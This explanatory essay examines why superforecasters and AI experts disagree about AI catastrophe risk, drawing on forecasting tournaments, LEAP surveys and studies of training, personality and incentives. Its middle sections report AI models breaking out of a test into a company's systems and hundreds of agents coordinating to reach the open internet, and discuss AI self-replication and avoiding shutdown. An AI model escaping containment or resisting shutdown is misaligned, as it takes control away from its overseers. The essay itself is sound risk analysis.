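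Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who habitually expect little to happen do well on such questions, but the two camps disagree about whether that habit is safe when forecasting AI.

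The Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts of risks by 2100, but found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and the long-range risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So readers can't dismiss either the skeptics or the concerned as bad forecasters. But there were few questions and the groups differed little in skill, so the study could have missed a real connection.

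The next large batch of questions is due to be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasters now expect more from AI

The best evidence of how opinions have changed comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys that the Institute began in 2025. Respondents include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and a sample of the public.

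The Institute chose the members of the concerned group of 2023 because they were worried about AI, whereas a LEAP expert may think the danger is negligible. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. A quarter put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Because researchers disagree this much, a panel's median depends heavily on whom the organisers invite.

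In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Institute asked LEAP members how much AI would change society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so shifts in their answers reflect changes of mind rather than a change in who replied.

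Over nine months, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which cut the gap between the two groups by more than half. By the spring of 2026, their forecasts were nearly identical. The experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and the superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

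The same survey used a demanding definition of AGI. The system would have to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. It would also have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

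Strictly speaking, those are predictions about what the panel will agree on rather than what AI will be able to do. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of an early LEAP result after readers objected that it had misdescribed a question of this kind. The difference matters less here, since a panel of specialists would probably notice if AI could outperform nearly all professionals.

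The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on one near-term measure, the length of the software tasks AI can reliably complete. METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimates this length in hours of a human expert's time. The superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. Both groups expected the task length at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

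On this panel, superforecasters and experts now almost agree on how capable AI will become. If their earlier disagreement about this had been the main reason for their split over catastrophe, the superforecasters should now be about as worried as the experts.

The scale measures how much a technology changes society, for good or ill, so people can come to expect AI to change society more without expecting more harm. About 70% of the superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

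### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

In its ninth LEAP survey, held from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. This is essentially what the 2022 tournament called a catastrophe. Members also answered assuming slow progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant, and assuming rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

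The superforecasters' medians in the table come from insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The experts' conditional forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.88% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
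| 2100 | 2.4% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%. Four years later, after AI has progressed much faster than they expected, the figure is 2.4%. That is roughly what we'd expect if they had changed their minds about AI's abilities but not its dangers.

Their forecast for 2030 changed much more. It was 0.01% in 2022, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and has since risen tenfold, even though the newer forecast covers only about half as much time. Perhaps superforecasters now expect some of the danger sooner without thinking the century as a whole much more dangerous. That would fit an explanation based on timing, but numbers this small are hard to be confident about. The superforecasters in LEAP may also be largely different people from those in the tournament.

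The gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts has narrowed since 2022, most likely because the Institute asked different experts. In 2022 the experts' median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and in 2026 it is about twice as high. Nearly all of the change comes from the experts' median, which was 12% in 2022 and is 5% now. LEAP's experts also give a lower median forecast of catastrophe from all causes by 2100, at 10%, compared with 20% for the experts in the tournament, who included many people working on existential risk. Advances in AI are very unlikely to explain that difference.

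The 2023 concerned group was more worried than either panel. Its median forecast was a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years, six times the chance LEAP's experts give to a far smaller disaster.

The experts' forecasts do depend on AI facts. Their forecast for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. But even rapid progress, which would surprise most of them, raises the median expert's forecast only to 10%. Both groups' forecasts roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, as insider.gr reports. If that holds for 2100, the superforecasters' forecast would rise to about 5%, still about half the experts'. We would expect this pattern if the two groups agree on what rapid progress implies but started with different priors, or if they disagree about something that rapid progress wouldn't settle.

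The Institute also asked about smaller disasters, specifically the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. On this question the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, with a median of 70% compared with 62%. The public's median was 35%. Any catastrophe would also count as an event of this kind, so dividing each group's median for a catastrophe by its median for a smaller disaster gives a rough idea of how often the group expects such harm to grow into a catastrophe by 2050. The result is about 1 in 80 for the superforecasters and 1 in 31 for the experts.

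The superforecasters in LEAP therefore accept that AI will do serious harm, but doubt that the harm will grow until it kills hundreds of millions of people. The forecasters' written explanations fit this. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier disasters to bring protective rules. The reviewers of Carlsmith's argument had likewise agreed with him up to the first trillion dollars of damage, and disagreed about how much further the harm would go.

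Most of the much higher figures from 2026 describe other events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if organizations and governments carried on as usual. That is more than thirty times the LEAP experts' forecast for the same year. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts $100 billion of damage, a million deaths, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe.

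### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published new forecasts by the 22 participants of 2023, or by the tournament's superforecasters as a group, on their original questions. Without those forecasts, which would be the most important evidence here, we can compare only the medians of different panels, and those would not show movement among people with extreme views. For example, a skeptic whose forecast has risen tenfold since 2023, from 0.1% to 1%, would still be below the LEAP superforecasters' median.

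The 2026 survey also closed about a month before OpenAI disclosed, in July, that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Other developers soon reported similar incidents, and METR and OpenAI later described how hundreds of AI agents had worked together to reach the open internet. Skeptics had said that this kind of evidence, about control, could change their minds, but the LEAP members gave their forecasts before any of it was public. The Institute's tenth LEAP survey was about the benefits of AI, such as longer lives and greater wealth.

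The Institute has newer forecasts from four leading AI models, collected on a dashboard it launched in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the dashboard. On September 10, the models' median forecast for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Those figures are higher than the LEAP experts', but there are no earlier forecasts by the same models, so we can't tell whether July's events made any difference.

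The models' forecasts for 2050 also differ, ranging from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). An AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July, but that result is no better evidence of accuracy in forecasting 2100 than the superforecasters' own record.

### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

The 2023 participants chose in advance some events that they thought would change their forecasts. None of those below has clearly happened, though for two of them something related has happened that the participants who proposed them would have found very interesting.

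One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI model could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The incidents of July 2026 are relevant because AI agents got past the limits people had set for them. But a system that breaks out of a test and reaches the internet may still be unable to pay for the computers it needs, or to keep running once its owners notice. Neither METR nor the Institute seems to have announced that a model has met the condition.

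The wording is open to interpretation. When Rosenberg and colleagues published their report in 2024, one reader asked whether an AI would pass if its remaining copies replaced any that somebody switched off, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters. The second is much harder for the largest models, which need specialized hardware.

Even a clear finding might not bring the sides together, because skeptics could find it reassuring that the AI misbehaved while people could still stop it. The concerned group expected to be less worried if the deadline passed without a finding, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

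Another crux was whether people's own peers would change their minds. For the concerned group, that meant leading alignment researchers becoming less worried, but recent public statements by such researchers suggest the opposite. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. For the skeptics, whose peers are mostly superforecasters, the nearest available measure is the small rise from 2.13% to 2.4%, which gives them little reason to change their forecasts.

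Another question, which the Institute used in an example published with the study, was whether a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but accounts of it describe a breach of computer systems, not casualties, so it seems to fall well short of that threshold. More than three years remain in which such an attack could happen.

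The question about explosive economic growth has the longest deadline, 2070. Since 2023, world output has not come close to rising 15% above its previous peak in a single year. Both groups would have predicted that, so it is almost no evidence for either.

The exact wording of a forecasting question can also exclude a large event. In the 2026 survey, LEAP members gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

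Still, the suspension is evidence about how governments respond to AI, one of the four main disputes in 2023. By September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also talking about slowing down, according to insider.gr. A forecaster who became more worried in July because AI systems had escaped control might have become less worried by autumn because people were reacting. Three of the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts for much the same reason in 2023. The year's events could therefore have changed much of a forecaster's reasoning without changing their overall forecast.

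### Public changes of mind

Some prominent people have publicly expressed more worry. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023. He cited his age but also warned that the technology was becoming more dangerous. Harford reports that Hinton recently called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

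Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. Christiano had worried about AI for years, but he now thinks the danger could come sooner. Similarly, a participant in the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% said after the results came out that he would now put it significantly higher, probably above 30%. If concerned people become more concerned while skeptics stay where they are, the new facts have widened the gap.

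A few such stories prove very little, because any large group will include people who have changed their minds in either direction. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both LEAP surveys, 15% (roughly 40 people) raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by more than one level on the ten-level scale, and 11% (roughly 30) lowered theirs by more than one level. A journalist could interview ten people from either group and report a trend. Shifts toward alarm are also more newsworthy than shifts toward reassurance, particularly after an incident like the one in July.

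Other prominent skeptics have not changed their views. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, republished a 2024 essay under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they write that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of two years ago. They object that nobody has a tested method for calculating the chance that AI will end humanity, so the estimates are guesses, even though they look like measurements. They don't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

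They compare such an estimate to an announcement that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. Anyone who heard it would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes the public an explanation of where the forecast came from. More capable AI doesn't resolve this objection, because the objection is about what can justify a probability at all.

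## Do training, personality or social incentives account for the split?

The two groups of 2023 reasoned differently, and Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why. The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics preferred to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The researchers suggest that professional training, personality, social incentives and knowledge of AI may be partly responsible, but they didn't test any of these explanations.

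Training, personality and social incentives could help explain the split even if forecasters disagree only about AI. These factors may lead people with access to the same evidence to believe different things about AI.

### Training

Superforecasters learn to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before). To predict whether a new ceasefire will last a year, they would first check how long earlier ceasefires lasted. This habit gives them a very low starting estimate for human extinction, which has never happened. AI safety researchers spend much of their time on arguments such as instrumental convergence, which people in other jobs may never encounter.

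Two skeptics linked their views to their past. Gus had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to think they deserve a high degree of skepticism. Ash doubted that AI could wipe out humanity without great advances in robotics, and thought this might be because "I'm too aware of the foibles of machines".

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study wondered whether academic philosophy teaches the same caution. Many philosophical arguments convince their proponents but never win over the profession, so people who know the field well may learn not to trust argument very much. The reader contrasted this with LessWrong, an online forum whose members also take arguments very seriously but have agreed on some big questions. People who learned to argue there might trust argument more.

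Philosophical thinking could just as easily be expected to increase worry about AI as to reduce it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a distinction that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt drew between two approaches to AI safety. Engineers reason from the problems of existing systems, while philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems and will consider thought experiments that today's systems make implausible. On this account, thinking like a philosopher leads people toward worry about AI. Because philosophy could be used to explain either more worry or less, it explains little about the split until someone measures which effect occurs.

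Field surveyed experts to see how their views of AI risk relate to what they have learned. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the idea, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

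Some differences look larger when we compare groups. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The table shows average agreement by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
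|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

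The safety researchers stand out, but their figures almost certainly come from only seven people, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of these researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

A group this small could produce much of the correlation by itself. Suppose seven people in a sample of 111 scored two points higher than the rest on the five-level familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinions. With the differences of opinion in the table and a plausible spread of familiarity scores, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.13, more than half the size of the one Field found.

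Another problem is that Field measured whether people knew the vocabulary of AI safety, and someone can accept an idea without knowing its name. Self-preservation is a standard example of instrumental convergence. About half of all respondents agreed with the statement about it in the last row of the table, although most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". The occupations also differed less on this statement than on any other in the table. Many of the experts who were unfamiliar with the term may therefore have had little to learn from an explanation of it.

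Even a strong correlation between knowing AI safety ideas and worrying about AI would not show whether people worry because they have learned the ideas or learn them because they worry. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites his survey as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" their exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The survey can't show this, because it didn't follow people over time as they learned these ideas.

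### Does learning the arguments change minds?

Field's survey included a small experiment relevant to this question. He randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short passages and compared their agreement with the nine statements before and after reading. Three passages warned about dangerous technology. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, another was by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the third was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a vivid scenario in the near future. The fourth passage was a magazine article about AI that avoided the topics of AGI and extinction.

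Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, far less than training in AI safety would. Some objections suggest that more passages of this kind would not have helped. One participant complained that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

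A longer presentation had more effect on people who were new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

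Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
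| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The experts' average rests on two people who changed their answers.)

This is what we would expect if hearing the arguments for the first time raises people's estimates and hearing them again does little. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and its median estimate was already about 50%. That is ten times what AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, though theirs didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. Respondents had also just heard one of the survey's authors make his case, which may have pressured them somewhat. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted.

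Another result from the same evening counts against the simplest version of the training explanation. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as people who knew little about it, so greater familiarity didn't go with greater worry, at least among those interested enough to attend.

Two other sources find that familiarity with AI risk is linked, at least weakly, to concern about it. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* analyzes interviews that Vael Gates held with about 100 AI researchers in 2022. Those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments for risk. The analysis also suggests, tentatively, that the interviews had more lasting effects on newcomers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues.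 Those who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates of them. Neither result shows whether the familiarity or the concern came first.

The AI researchers could also make the charge of ignorance against people who are concerned about AI. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the 671 researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Field's data slightly support this view, because his most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the engineering side of machine learning. Each side can therefore point to something the other knows less about and say that the other would agree if it knew more.

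But people with similar training often disagree. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had all published at the same few venues assumed, as instructed, that AI would eventually match people at every task. About 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, while 10% put it at 25% or more. In the adversarial collaboration, two of the skeptics were domain experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong records in short-range forecasting.

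Unfamiliar arguments also can't explain the gap that remained in 2023, since by then the skeptics could summarise most of the case for concern. If training still caused disagreement, it must have done so through habits that a few weeks of reading wouldn't change, such as starting from base rates.

A habit of starting from base rates would lower a person's estimates of every unprecedented disaster, while knowledge of AI safety would raise only their estimates for AI. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which fits a general habit better. Researchers could test this directly by teaching base rates to a random half of a group of AI researchers and the case for AI risk to a random half of a group of forecasters, and asking everyone about several unrelated dangers a year later.

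### Personality

The 2023 skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and answered emails more fully than the concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the skeptics might be more conscientious. Some early readers of their report guessed that the concerned group might be higher in openness to experience. The study didn't measure either trait.

The skeptics' diligence has simpler explanations. The researchers gave them more to read, and the concerned participants may have had less time to spare from other work. Nine of the skeptics were also superforecasters, a title people earn by revising their answers to dozens of questions over many months. Superforecasters who were concerned about AI might have been just as diligent. Comparing them with skeptical superforecasters would show whether diligence is related to the forecast.

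It is also unclear why conscientiousness would lead to a low estimate. A careful person might work through every step a catastrophe requires and decide the whole sequence is unlikely, or might go through all the ways safety measures can fail and end up very worried.

Openness is a more plausible mechanism. In psychology, the word means a mix of imagination, curiosity and a liking for new ideas and experiences. People high in openness might find it easier to picture a world unlike the present one, and might enjoy following a theoretical argument to a strange conclusion.

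The nearest research is on the general public's attitudes toward AI rather than forecasters' probabilities. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which asked people to judge short scenarios about what AI might do, notes that earlier studies linked openness to more positive attitudes toward technology, including AI. This seems to be the opposite of what the reviewers guessed. Both could be right if openness makes people expect larger changes of every kind. That would fit the concerned group of 2023, who expected more than the skeptics did of both the best and the worst outcomes. But this explanation is a guess, and the participants' personalities remain unknown.

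We also shouldn't assume that concerned forecasters are open-minded and skeptics are closed-minded. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were more open-minded thinkers than the other volunteers, meaning that they were more willing to consider evidence against their own views. A person can have this kind of open-mindedness without a taste for novelty, or the reverse.

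*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* also measured people's willingness to take risks, on the hypothesis that cautious people would be more likely to see AI as a threat. Caution may well affect attitudes to AI, but it shouldn't affect a forecast. Two climbers can agree that a rope has a one in a thousand chance of breaking, even if only one of them is willing to climb. When members of the public say how risky AI feels, their answers combine how likely they think harm is with how much they would mind it. Forecasters are supposed to separate the two, though they may not always succeed.

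The concerned participants may prefer theory because their position requires it, not because of their personalities. Another comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that nobody has yet built AGI or a technology that killed everyone. A skeptic can therefore appeal to history alone, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it would happen. The concerned participants might argue quite differently about other subjects, and they did use historical cases when they had them, such as the extinctions that followed the spread of humans.

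To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure people's traits before asking about AI, then see how the same people argue about several topics. They would also need far more than 11 people on each side, because with so few, only a very large difference in personality would stand out from chance.

### Social incentives

People often find it easier to believe what suits them. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, and Rosenberg and colleagues mention it as one possible reason eight weeks of debate had so little effect.

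One reader of the Institute's summary thought that the concerned side had stronger motives for its view. If AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, and they may also find an almost religious meaning in a story about doom and salvation. A superforecaster, the reader argued, has little to lose by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. There are also more ordinary motives, since someone whose salary comes from a grant to prevent a catastrophe, and whose friends do similar work, would have a lot to lose by deciding that the catastrophe won't happen.

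The reader accepted that superforecasters might also have some reason for bias, and it isn't hard to think of several. They owe their standing to a reputation for sober judgment, which they could damage by announcing that machines may kill everyone. Having built that reputation on base rates, they may take some pride in the method. Engineers who build AI have a reason to think that their life's work is harmless, and their employers have products to sell. (The commercial motive can point the other way as well, because a company may like its customers to think that its product is extraordinarily powerful.)

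Forecasters on both sides also face little risk of embarrassment. If a skeptic is wrong about extinction, nobody will be alive to criticize them. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 25% chance can say, if humanity survives, that they thought survival was more likely.

Blake, a skeptic, wrote that the concerned side "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Some evidence supports this. Many of the 2022 experts had attended effective altruism meetups, and the study's funder recommended most of the concerned participants in 2023. But superforecasters are also a small community. Members of a close community can think alike because they influence each other, but also because people join communities whose members already share their views.

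Participants in each group said they expected to respond much more to a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. One is *normative influence*, where people go along with their peers because they want to belong or habitually defer to them. The other is *informational influence*, where people take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign that new evidence has appeared. The researchers think informational influence is the more likely explanation, but they couldn't separate the two.

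The forecast changes in 2023 count against the strongest version of the suspicion, that motives controlled the forecasts. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and five of the skeptics raised theirs. Those changes would be unlikely if the concerned group were forecasting to feel important and the skeptics to look sober. Superforecasters also don't seem afraid to say alarming things. On the LEAP panel in 2026, they were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller AI disasters. Motives may still have limited how much people changed their forecasts.

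Field's survey gives a rough check on commercial interest. Industry professionals agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, as you would expect if they had a commercial motive. But they agreed less than academics that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, with an average of 1.86 compared with 2.29. The industry averages seem to come from only 14 people, so neither difference is reliable. Working in the industry also doesn't guarantee a low forecast, as the one by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger shows.

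Payment could also have distorted the forecasts, because the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers, which might have encouraged them to stay close to their own group. But holding an unusual opinion didn't reduce those rewards, and everyone had to predict both groups' answers. If doing so had pulled forecasts toward those answers, it should also have drawn the two groups together. In 2023 the researchers paid by the hour, and the gap still didn't close.

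Motivated reasoning is hard to detect from behavior alone, even in a laboratory. Jern and colleagues showed that unbiased people with different background beliefs could have responded in the same way as the participants in the 1979 death penalty experiment, which had looked like a clear case of motivated reasoning. AI forecasters also have very different background beliefs, so their failure to agree can't show that any of them engaged in motivated reasoning.

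A better test would change the motive and keep the information the same. Experimenters could randomly assign safety researchers to publish forecasts under their own names or to give them anonymously. If the signed forecasts were higher, pressure from colleagues would be a likely cause. The same experiment with superforecasters would show whether their signed forecasts were lower than their anonymous ones. These experiments would detect only what people are unwilling to say in public, not motives that have changed what they sincerely believe. Researchers might detect those motives by following the same people as they move into or out of jobs in AI safety.

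### Why the cause of a belief doesn't settle its truth

A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to collapse will earn money if she believes him. His incentive is a good reason to get a second opinion, but not to conclude that the roof is sound. If he gives the same warning about every roof in town, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change her estimate of the chance of collapse. The warning should lower her estimate only if he gives it more often about sound roofs than about rotten ones.

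The same is true of forecasts about AI. If someone proved that the concerned forecasters would give 25% whatever the facts were, their forecasts would stop being evidence of danger but wouldn't become evidence of safety. Likewise, proving that the skeptics would give 0.1% regardless wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. Someone who completely discounted both groups' forecasts would be left with their own prior and still have to judge the arguments.

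People tend to look for motives only on the side they disagree with. Skeptics tend to notice that safety researchers are paid to work on AI's dangers but overlook that AI companies profit from denying them, and concerned forecasters tend to do the reverse. Either may be right about the other side's motives, but neither should lower their trust in only that side without evidence that its motives are stronger.

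Some causes of a belief also support it. A geologist believes that continents move because her teachers told her so, and they told her because other geologists had measured the movement. If the continents had been still, she would probably have learned something different. We should therefore ask whether a given cause would have led to a different belief if the facts had been different.

A cheerful temperament isn't evidence that the world is safe, because people don't inherit cheerfulness as a result of the world being safe. Robin Hanson made a similar argument about priors. If temperament explained much of the split, both sides would therefore have a reason to move toward each other. Training can give forecasters a better reason for their views, because they can learn from methods that have worked. Superforecasters have done well using base rates on questions about the next year or two,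 but neither they nor safety researchers have a record of forecasting events as distant as 2100.
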